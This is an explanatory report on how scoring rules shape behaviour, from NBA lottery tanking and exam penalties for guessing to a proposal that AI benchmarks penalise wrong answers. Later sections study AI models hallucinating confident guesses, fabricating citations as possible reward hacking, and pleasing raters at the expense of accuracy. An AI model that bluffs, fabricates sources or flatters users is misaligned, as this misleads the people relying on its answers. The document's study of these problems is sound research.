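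The teams approved a new lottery in May 2026 by 29 votes to 1. It covers three drafts, starting in 2027, and gives the best odds to weak teams that are not among the very worst.

| Team's finish | Balls | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% |
| Fourth-worst to tenth-worst | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 2 | 5.4% |
| Loser of the game between seventh and eighth in each conference | 1 | 2.7% |

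A team that drops from fourth-worst to third-worst now loses a third of its chance of the first pick. theScore's *NBA approves lottery reform, anti-tanking measures* reports that the bottom three places are known as the relegation zone. Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) explains that the lottery also decides all 16 picks. The seven teams with three lottery balls each therefore gain nothing by swapping places.

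The best teams in the lottery still have some incentive to lose. A team that finishes tenth in its conference gets two lottery balls and a chance to reach the playoffs through the play-in, a short series of qualifying games. A team that finishes eleventh misses the play-in but normally gets three balls. Bob Ferry, then general manager of the Washington Bullets, warned in 1984 that equal odds might make some teams prefer to miss the playoffs. The Dallas Mavericks threw away their last two games of 2022–23 while they could still qualify, although CBS Sports says their main aim was to keep a draft pick they would otherwise have owed another team.

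*Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026) proposes a lottery that favours teams with poor long-term results and little previous help from the draft, which would reduce the benefit of losing in any one season. The paper acknowledges that teams might still prefer to miss the playoffs when the new players are exceptionally good. It suggests a procedure that gives teams a reason to reveal this preference, so that the league can admit playoff teams to the lottery in those years.

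Besides changing the odds, the NBA's plan gives the commissioner more power to punish tanking by reducing a team's odds or moving its pick. *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* (Bellus, 2026) reports that, before the 2026–27 season, bookmakers' forecasts of each team's wins pointed to a more even league. Forecasts are weak evidence of what teams will do, and no eliminated team will play under the new odds until the spring of 2027.

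## Exams: marks deducted for wrong answers

Many exam boards deduct marks for wrong answers in multiple-choice exams so that candidates gain nothing by guessing blindly instead of leaving a question blank. This is the closest human precedent for penalising AI models for errors. But the largest recent changes removed such deductions, from Chile's university entrance test in 2014 and from the SAT, an admissions test for American universities, in 2016.

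### What the deduction rewards

Suppose a question has k options, one of them right, and a wrong answer costs d marks. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so it earns on average

1/k − d(k − 1)/k,

which is zero when d = 1/(k − 1). Testing researchers call this deduction the correction for guessing. It is a quarter of a mark on a five-option question and a third of a mark on a four-option one.

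As its name suggests, the formula cancels the marks a candidate can expect to gain by guessing blindly. If a candidate knows 50 answers on an 80-question test and guesses the other 30, about six guesses will be right and 24 wrong. Deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer removes six marks and brings the score from 56 back to 50.

A candidate who can rule out even one wrong option has a better chance of answering correctly than by guessing blindly. The table shows the expected mark for answering a five-option question after ruling out options.

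| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Average marks, no deduction | Average marks, deduction of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The general formula for an error penalty gives a break-even probability of 1/k when L = 1/(k − 1), which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Candidates who want the highest average score therefore never have a reason to leave a question blank. The correction removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but it does not reward candidates for withholding doubtful answers. An AI benchmark with L = 1 would reward this, because answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

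If all candidates answer every question, the deduction does not change their ranking. A candidate with R right answers out of N scores R − (N − R)/4, or 1.25R − 0.25N, which gives the same ranking as R. The deduction can change the ranking only if some candidates leave questions blank.

### What happened when Chile dropped the deduction

Chile's entrance test at the time, the PSU, deducted a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. The Council of Rectors' *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments* announced that the deduction would end with the December sitting. Candidates would no longer face the pressure of deciding whether to skip a question, and the test would measure their knowledge and skills without other factors interfering. The education company Pearson had recommended the change in a 2013 evaluation.

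Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, used the change to test whether deductions discourage guessing more among women than among men. The new rule applied to every candidate, so there was no control group that still faced deductions. They compared the gap between men and women before and after the change, because a harder or easier exam would not alter that gap if it affected both sexes equally.

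Under the old rule, women skipped considerably more questions than men, and this gap shrank when the deduction was removed. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. High performers may have gained most because they had been giving up the most valuable guesses. A candidate who can narrow a question down to two options loses an average of 0.38 marks by skipping it, compared with 0.06 for one who can rule out only one option.

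The evidence on skipping is stronger than the evidence on scores. According to the Council of Rectors, the sample papers for the first sitting without the deduction also reflected a revised curriculum. New content could have favoured one sex in some subjects and so changed the gap in scores. It is harder to see why the new content would have led women in particular to leave fewer blanks, which the new scoring rule encouraged.

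The Chilean change worked through instructions that candidates knew when they sat the exam, so it is good evidence of how test-takers respond to a stated rule. It is weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a benchmark, because a developer's choices are more like a school's decision about what to teach than a candidate's decision about one question.

### Why people skip questions they should answer

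Under a correction for guessing, people with partial knowledge lower their expected score each time they leave a question blank. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) studied this behaviour in an experiment with 406 men and women in the Boston area. They answered practice questions from SAT history tests, some with a deduction for wrong answers and some without.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports that every participant answered every question when there was no deduction for wrong answers. When wrong answers lost marks, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew the material as well and were just as confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of this gap, and emphasising that the test was an evaluation did not change it. Among participants with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions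 scored significantly worse.

This experiment isolates the effect of the rule more cleanly than the Chilean data do, because Baldiga decided who faced a deduction. However, the stakes were much lower than in a university entrance exam.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel found a similar pattern in about 10,000 tests from a mathematics contest. A blank earned some credit on half the questions and, like a wrong answer, nothing on the other half. Women left 0.17 standard deviations more blanks than men where blanks earned nothing, and the gap was 0.14 standard deviations wider where blanks earned credit. The extra blanks lowered women's ranking by about ten places. In a later survey, women reported less confidence and more risk aversion than men, and risk aversion explained most of the difference in guessing.

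The two studies reach different conclusions about confidence and about how much of the gap comes from attitude to risk, but both find that men and women with similar knowledge can respond differently to the same scoring rule.

Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, studied a Spanish exam for doctors that reduced the number of options per question. The number fell from five in 2014 to four in 2015, according to WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024). After the change, the deduction for a wrong answer was at the level that makes a blind guess worth zero on average, which is a third of a mark with four options. With five options, the same deduction would have made a blind guess lose 0.07 marks on average, so candidates with no idea of the answer had a good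 reason to skip before the change.

Women answered fewer questions than men in this exam too. Setting the deduction at the neutral level closed the gap only among candidates who answered most of the questions. Among the others, the gap remained even though no answer now had a negative expected value.

Turkish data make it less likely that women are more cautious in every exam. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* used administrative records from the college admissions test, in which candidates follow different tracks and the effective deduction varies between sections. Women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on difficult questions, but men skipped more in literature. A fixed dislike of risk would not produce opposite gaps in different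 subjects. Candidates' views of their own ability explained part of the pattern.

Deductions do not always harm women's results either. In one exam, the questions that carried a deduction varied at random between students. Women scored higher than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on those with a deduction. Stronger students, more of whom were women, did relatively better under the deduction.

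### How much the skipping costs

Whether this matters for admissions depends on how likely candidates were to get the skipped questions right. Akyol, Key and Krishna's *Hit or miss?* (2022) estimated this for the Turkish university entrance exam using only the pattern of candidates' total scores, without their answers to individual questions.

The method relies on some totals being much more likely than others. In a section of 45 five-option questions with a quarter-mark deduction for wrong answers, each error lowers the maximum score by 1.25, so a candidate who answers everything can score 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on. A score of 44 is possible only if the candidate leaves a question blank. Peaks in the distribution of scores at intervals of 1.25 therefore indicate how many candidates answered every question, and researchers can use a model to estimate from these peaks how sure candidates wanted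 to be before answering.

Women and high-ability candidates were more averse to risk. But VoxEU's *Precision versus bias multiple choice exams*, a summary of the research, gives similar thresholds for high-ability men and women. The men skipped a question if their chance of being right was below about 26%, and the women if it was below about 27%. The break-even probability was 20%, so both groups were slightly too cautious. Answering at 26% gains 0.075 marks on average, so a candidate who skipped ten such questions would lose less than one mark.

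*Hit or miss?* therefore concludes that differences in risk aversion have little effect on scores, and that a larger deduction would make the exam more precise while adding hardly any bias against women. This calculation assumes that candidates judge their chances correctly. Someone who feels 25% sure but would be right half the time loses 0.38 marks on average by skipping, five times the loss at the men's threshold. The Turkish evidence on self-assessment suggests that such misjudgements partly explain why candidates leave blanks.

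The Chilean and Turkish findings both indicate that a deduction disadvantages women somewhat, and both place much of the excess caution among strong candidates. They differ over whether the effect on scores is large enough to matter. Chile is the better guide to the direction of the effect because its rule actually changed, whereas the Turkish result comes from a model fitted to one rule and used to predict the effect of another.

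### Why the SAT dropped its deduction

The old SAT took off a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer on a five-option question. The redesigned test, which began in March 2016 according to the College Board's *Official SAT Study Guide*, awards one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The College Board, which owns the SAT, wanted candidates to give their best answer to every question without fear of losing marks. It also wanted to discourage test-taking strategies unrelated to the subject.

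The SAT also faced commercial competition. Education Week (2014) reported that the rival ACT, which had no deduction, had overtaken the SAT two years earlier. In the class of 2013, 1.8 million students took the ACT and 1.7 million took the SAT. David Coleman, then head of the College Board, said that students found admissions tests mysterious and doubted that either test let them show their best work. The timing does not prove that competition caused the change to the scoring rule, which was one part of a much wider redesign.

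Strategy still mattered under the new rule. Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) describes two hypothetical, equally slow students who reach question 10 of a 20-question section with a few seconds left. One starts on question 11, while the other fills in random answers for the last ten questions and gains two marks on average, which puts their score 20% above the first student's. On the redesigned test the gain would be 2.5 marks, because the College Board also cut the number of options from five to four. The College Board had found that the fifth option added little to the measurement, according to Education Week.

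*A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026) proposes to give a quarter of a mark for every blank. Students short of time would then get the average value of a random guess without having to stop work and fill in the answer sheet. If a candidate has R right answers, W wrong ones and B blanks out of N questions, the score becomes

R + B/4 = N/4 + (3/4)(R − W/3).

The expression in the last brackets is the score with the usual correction for guessing on four-option questions. The proposal would therefore restore the deduction on a different scale, without subtracting marks.

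*On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* proves that rewarding blanks and penalising errors give the same incentives only to candidates who are indifferent to risk. Wording alone can also change how candidates answer. In *Framing effects on risk-taking behavior*, Balart, Ezquerra and Hernandez-Arenaz (2022) presented the same scoring to some students as losses from a full score. These students left 18–20% fewer blanks, but their scores did not rise and may have fallen, which suggests that the additional answers were little better than guesses.

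### What a corrected score measures

Supporters of deductions want to reduce the noise that lucky guesses add to scores. Suppose one candidate knows 42 answers on an 80-question test, another knows 40, and both guess the rest blindly from five options. The weaker candidate will outscore the stronger one just over a quarter of the time. If both leave the questions they do not know blank, the stronger candidate always scores two marks more.

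*Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* used simulations of candidates who choose whether to answer to find the best deduction, which was relatively high. Deductions put risk-averse candidates at a disadvantage, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error that the deductions prevented. The result held whether candidates knew answers fully or only partly, and when the exam had a pass mark.

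*To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) is a main statement of the opposing case. It starts from the point that, under the correction for guessing, leaving a question blank never raises a candidate's expected score. Yet exam boards have often combined the correction with instructions that discourage guessing. A candidate who obeys these instructions can score lower than an equally knowledgeable one who ignores them.

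Real candidates also differ in what they want and in how well they judge their own chances. Budescu and Bar-Hillel argue that no instruction suits all of them. Even the advice to answer whenever they have partial knowledge, though usually beneficial, depends on their recognising when they have it. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, because every candidate's best strategy is then simply to answer every question.

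Suppose two candidates can each narrow 20 questions to two options, and one answers them all while the other skips them all. With a quarter of a mark deducted for each wrong answer, the first scores 7.5 marks more on average, although they know the same amount. The gap reflects attitude to risk, or skill at judging one's own knowledge, rather than knowledge of the subject. If only right answers counted, the same behaviour would widen the average gap to ten marks. Budescu and Bar-Hillel's recommendation therefore works only if dropping the deduction leads the cautious candidate to answer. It did so completely in Baldiga's experiment and partly in Chile.

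Part of the disagreement is over whether to minimise noise or bias. Luck affects everyone and tends to even out over many questions and candidates, but a scoring rule that lowers one group's marks does so at every sitting. An examiner who cares about average precision can accept a small bias in return for much less noise. Iriberri and Rey-Biel prioritise equal treatment of men and women, and conclude that a gender-neutral rule must score wrong answers and blanks alike.

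Others think the ability to judge one's own uncertainty is worth measuring. PsyPost's *Updating the multiple choice test reveals a hidden cognitive advantage in women* describes a puzzle test in which some participants could spread tokens over the possible answers according to their confidence. Women outperformed men in this format because they distributed their tokens more efficiently. The researchers consider this kind of risk assessment a basic part of fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. The token format can reverse the disadvantage women face when they must either answer or skip.

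### Which of these effects an AI test should want

If a chemistry exam deducts marks for wrong answers, its scores partly reflect how well students judge their own knowledge, which makes it a less accurate test of chemistry. In an AI benchmark with the same penalty, that skill is one of the main things the scores are supposed to measure. Users benefit from a model that answers when it is likely to be right and abstains otherwise. If two models can answer the same questions correctly and one is better at abstaining from the rest, the benchmark should rank that one higher.

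An examiner doesn't want to reward or punish a candidate's attitude to risk, which is a personal trait. But a benchmark designer who sets L = 3 has decided that users are better off without answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. A model that answers when it is only 40% likely to be right is therefore making a mistake, and the score should reflect that. The effect of attitude to risk on the score is a problem only if readers treat the score as a measure of knowledge, which is a reason to publish accuracy and the error rate alongside it.

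Counting only right answers does not stop attitude to risk from affecting AI scores either. Budescu and Bar-Hillel's remedy relies on test-takers knowing that blanks score zero. GPT-5-mini, for instance, left most SimpleQA questions unanswered under binary grading until it was instructed to guess.

Lucky guesses are a smaller problem for AI benchmarks than for exams. A model that guesses blindly on 1,000 four-option questions will get about 250 right, and luck will usually change that by fewer than 30. On free-form questions, blind guesses rarely succeed, so the correction for guessing would be tiny. For a birthday with 365 possible dates, it would be 1/364 of a mark. A larger penalty has to be justified by the harm that errors do to users, which is not the justification exam boards have used. The exam evidence also covers deductions of only about a quarter or a third of a mark, so it is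 a poor guide to how anyone would behave under L = 3.

Sensitivity to wording would be a fault in either setting. If a model abstained less often because the prompt described the same penalties as losses from a full score, its result would depend partly on the benchmark designer's phrasing. The designer could check for this by asking the same questions with several equivalent descriptions of the scoring rule.

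It also matters whether the test-taker knows the rule. The Council of Rectors' *Liceo de San Bernardo* describes an earlier Chilean sitting, when the deduction still applied but one room received instructions that did not match it. Officials marked that room's language test without the deduction because the candidates had answered on that basis. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, by contrast, applied a penalty that the AI products had not been told about. That would be unfair to an exam candidate, but it suits a test of how often a product gives wrong answers in ordinary use, when no one has told it how serious an error would be.

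## The proposal to penalise errors on existing AI benchmarks

In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed that AI benchmarks should deduct marks for wrong answers, as India's JEE and NEET entrance tests do and earlier versions of the SAT did. Other researchers had already built separate tests that penalise hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues wanted the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. *Nature* published a revised version of their paper in April 2026. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, whose models these benchmarks rank.

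### Why errors arise and why they persist

The argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if they appeared in that text. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often a new birthday question will concern someone whose birthday did not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Their proof treats the missing birthdays as random dates drawn after training, so nothing the model has learned can help it choose the right one. The result assumes that the model's probabilities broadly match those of its training text. Later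 training can break that match by teaching the model to abstain, so the theorem explains why pretraining produces errors but not why they remain after later training.

Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on binary grading, because it makes guessing the best strategy even for a model that can search the web.

Kalai and colleagues' next premise is less certain. They state that developers in effect optimise these benchmark scores throughout their work, from the choice of data to the choice of algorithm, but they give no example of a developer that rejected a technique because it lowered accuracy. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample. The model got fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini because it abstained on most of them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also rank abstaining above answering wrongly. GPT-5-mini may have done better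 than o4-mini on benchmarks that buyers care about more, so OpenAI did not necessarily sacrifice any headline results. Still, the release suggests that accuracy scoring discourages abstention without preventing it.

The last premise is that new hallucination tests cannot outweigh the main benchmarks. The 2025 preprint contrasts hallucination with models' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One new test can correct that habit, because dropping the word does not lower scores on other tests. A model that abstains more often loses points on almost every accuracy benchmark, and one hallucination test cannot make up for this. The preprint quotes Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, which noted that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain wide adoption. However, this reasoning assumes that all benchmarks have roughly equal influence, and a single test that buyers followed closely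 could matter more than dozens with little following.

### The ten evaluations

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading was. Two combined existing tests, and the other two each used a test of their own.

| Leaderboard | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | Some on WildBench |
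| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | None |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Three tests appear on both of the combined leaderboards, so there are ten distinct tests in all. Kalai and colleagues chose this small sample themselves, but adding the four benchmarks that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examined brings the total to 14. Of these, only WildBench gives any credit for abstaining.

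HELM, a large collection of evaluations that began at Stanford, also contains tests that reward abstention. In one, the model reads that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene of a bombing and has to say who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. This test is on HELM's safety leaderboard but not on Capabilities, the leaderboard HELM lists first. This supports the claim that tests of uncertainty exist but get less prominence.

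Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right, and for most models it was above 70%. Kalai and colleagues do not accept it as a measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

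The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, before *Nature* published the survey, but Kalai and colleagues kept it in because it had been among the field's most cited. Three of the survey's ten tests (BBH, MATH and MuSR) were included only because of that leaderboard. A benchmark can lose its influence before anyone persuades its owners to change the scoring, although whoever builds the replacement can choose a different rule from the start.

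### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an open rubric, an instruction that explains the scoring, to each question on existing benchmarks. With an error penalty of L = 3, they could tell the model that a mistake loses three points or, equivalently, that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

If a question does not state the penalty for errors, a model has to be equally cautious whatever the penalty is. A cautious model will score best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, so Kalai and colleagues expect no single model to be best. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. Developers then do not have to agree on the correct penalty, and even an arbitrary one gives them a clear target.

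Stating in the question that only correct answers counted reversed the order of OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini went from 4.6 percentage points behind o4-mini on accuracy to 1.6 points ahead, and both differences are statistically significant. OpenAI's announcement of the preprint had given higher accuracies without the instruction, 22% for GPT-5-mini and 24% for o4-mini, but the order was the same as the one Kalai and colleagues found without it.

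An open rubric without a penalty does not reduce errors, and in this case it more than tripled GPT-5-mini's error rate. But it does keep a developer whose model is cautious by default from losing places on an accuracy leaderboard, because the rubric shows when the model should guess.

### Which technique each rule favours

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The technique was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did, and otherwise replied "I don't know".

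The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. With L = 0 the score is accuracy, and with L = 1 it is the net score.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
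| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score by between 3 and 13 percentage points. But it also lowered the error rate (the difference between the first two columns of scores) from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the four models.

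A penalty of one point per wrong answer was enough to reverse this, even when the question did not mention the penalty. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave ten fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so the check raises its score once the penalty L is above about 0.5. A smaller penalty is enough for the other three models. The case for penalising errors therefore does not depend on open rubrics, which state the penalty in the question.

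When the scoring rule was stated, the check raised every score in the table, including accuracy. But accuracy scoring doesn't penalise errors, so for that score Kalai and colleagues changed the technique and had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The accuracy gain of one or two points therefore comes from a second attempt at the question, and is not evidence that accuracy scoring can favour abstention.

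Stating a one-point penalty also helped without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, a larger gain than the check had produced when the penalty was unstated, and adding the check then raised it by only another 0.04. A model that responds well to a stated penalty benefits less from a separate method for catching errors. Stating the penalty also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of the four models when the penalty was unstated, because it already abstained on about a third of the questions, but last when the penalty was stated.

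Under stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. They did abstain more as the penalty rose, with one exception. Later experiments have examined that response more closely.

The experiment shows which technique each scoring rule would favour, but no developer took part or had to decide what to release. A developer might reject the check for reasons that the scores leave out. The check needs three calls to the model per question instead of one, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for cost. SimpleQA tests short factual answers and is not among the ten evaluations in their survey. The experiment did not test whether an error penalty would favour the same kind of technique on SWE-bench, where the model has to repair software.

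### Unstated needs and the size of the penalty

People who ask a chatbot a question seldom say how sure it should be before it answers, so unstated rules are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could do well on an open-rubric benchmark with a model that abstains when a penalty is stated and guesses otherwise. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could also apply unstated penalties, sized to suit each question, to test whether a model can recognise how serious an error would be. Someone would then have to decide how harmful each error is, a judgement that open rubrics were meant to avoid.

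Setting the penalty for a wrong answer is difficult because the harm depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less damage than giving the wrong weight limit for a lift. Overstating that limit is also worse than understating it, but a single penalty for all wrong answers would treat both errors the same.

The choice of penalty can greatly change how models rank. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* applied two penalties to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The table gives four of these models' scores in points per hundred questions.

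| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |

With an error penalty of L = 1, o1-preview scored highest of the eight models. With L = 2, the highest scorer was Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly but left three-quarters unanswered. A program that never answered would have beaten all eight models under either penalty, though nobody had told the models that errors would be penalised.

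*The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can choose the one that reflects how harmful errors would be for them. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the break-even probability, so the range would show how harmful errors can be before the model is no longer worth consulting. But leaderboards attract attention partly because they give one ranking, and a developer could advertise the score at whichever penalty suited its model.

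### Whether users want to hear "I don't know"

Developers may keep their models confident because users like them that way. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that users would soon leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Its author saw something similar in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people took less notice of displays that flagged uncertain readings than of confident ones, even when the confident ones were wrong.

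The 30% figure is speculative. Kalai and colleagues do not estimate how many everyday questions a model would decline, and their 20% for birthdays is only an illustration. But an experiment supports the claim that users dislike abstentions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people in the United States to rate 18 responses from what looked like a live chatbot. The chatbot declined to answer zero, two or four questions, depending on the group, and half of its other responses were true and half false.

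Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they recognised the false answers as less accurate. They rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when the chatbot refused twice, but made no significant difference when it refused four times. Refusing some questions did not make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate.

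However, the participants had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Their ratings measure an immediate reaction and cannot show whether people would keep using a chatbot that had misled them about something important. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, found that professionals generally preferred "I don't know" to speculation in high-stakes work, though one threatened to use Google if the tool kept declining to answer.

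Live Science makes a similar exception for uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading, where errors are serious enough to justify caution. It also objects that a model needs more computing to estimate its own uncertainty, which would be costly for a service with millions of queries a day. The consistency check does need extra computing, but the instruction that raised Grok 4's net score by 0.20 added only a sentence or two to each question. Kalai and colleagues add that it can be easier for a model to identify its limits than to find the answer. A small model that can't understand Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that understands a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

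If a company's customers prefer false answers to refusals, the company would still have a reason to build a model that guesses even if accuracy benchmarks penalised errors. This objection weakens the prediction that developers will change how they optimise more than it weakens the case for the scoring rule.

### Faulty answer keys

An error penalty also raises the cost of mistakes in the benchmark itself. Suppose a share e of the published answers is wrong, and a model always gives the true answer. The benchmark will mark it wrong on that share of questions, so its average score is

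(1 − e) − eL,

which is below zero when e is greater than 1/(1 + L). With L = 9, a perfect model would do better to abstain from everything if more than 10% of the answer key were wrong.

Some benchmarks may be that inaccurate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. On those questions, a perfect model would average 0.84 points under binary grading, 0.35 with L = 3 and −0.62 with L = 9. The 99 questions were not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole exam may be lower. For MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an error rate of 6.5% overall and 57% for the virology questions. Researchers have since published a corrected version of 5,700 MMLU questions.

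Correcting an answer key can be difficult. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students reviewed 250 answers that graders had rejected and decided whether each fault lay with the benchmark, the grader or the model. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the answers and agreed on only 71%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key need not distort the ranking of models, since they affect every model. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check 612 questions from a medical benchmark, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed or had all failed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, upheld 125 of Claude's complaints. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all 12 models by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two that had been tied. This is reassuring for accuracy scores,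 but less so for scores that penalise errors, because a good model might abstain on an ambiguous question while a weaker one might happen to choose the answer in the key.

Another problem is that many benchmarks use a language model to mark responses. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so a bluff can go unpenalised.

### Other causes of hallucination

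Changing the scoring can remove only the errors that scoring encourages. The preprint lists several other causes of error, including false statements in the training text, questions unlike anything in that text, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two accounts that compete with or supplement the scoring explanation. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond to claims that hallucination is inevitable by arguing that a model can abstain when it is unsure.

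In the other account, the cause is training on human ratings. People tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to please them at the expense of accuracy. An error penalty on a benchmark would not change that training.

Models often invent references, even though most publications appear many times in the training text. The theorem about rare facts does not explain this well, which makes invented references a useful test. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether models do this because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi registered predictions in advance, then put 900 questions to 12 versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and others trained further.

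Further training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi expected that if rewards were responsible, the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. It was not, even after adding three more models gave the test more statistical power. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 48 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the others, which fits the incentive explanation better. But this could also be because those models had learned to follow instructions, and so supplied citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

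Even a clear result would have supported Kalai and colleagues only indirectly. The reward was for looking well sourced, and it would have reached the models through training on preferences, without any benchmark. If fabrication is rewarded mainly in this way, developers could reduce it by changing how they train, whether or not leaderboards change their scoring.

### Scoring abstention by what a model can do

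*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, published in September 2026, extends the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. It proposes scoring correct answers, errors and abstentions separately, and publishing each model's abstention rate beside its accuracy. Its main addition is to give credit for an abstention only on questions that the model cannot reliably answer. A model would get no credit for declining an easy question, so it could not score well by never answering.

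It is difficult to establish which questions a model cannot answer. Some are unanswerable for any model in the circumstances, such as the current time in a village when the model has no clock or internet access, and a benchmark can already include these. Other questions, such as those about a particular historical fact, can be answered by some models but not others, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* calls this case an open problem. A benchmark could ask the same question many times and measure how often the model is right, or group questions by difficulty as a rough substitute. Either way, the same "I don't know" could earn credit for one model and none for another, which would make a leaderboard harder to explain.

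Under the proposal, the benchmark would also report abstention rates by language and population group. A model should decline medical questions in Swahili if it would get them wrong, but the average score would hide that Swahili speakers get fewer answers. The benchmark would compare accuracy on attempted questions of equal difficulty to distinguish a real limit from excess caution.

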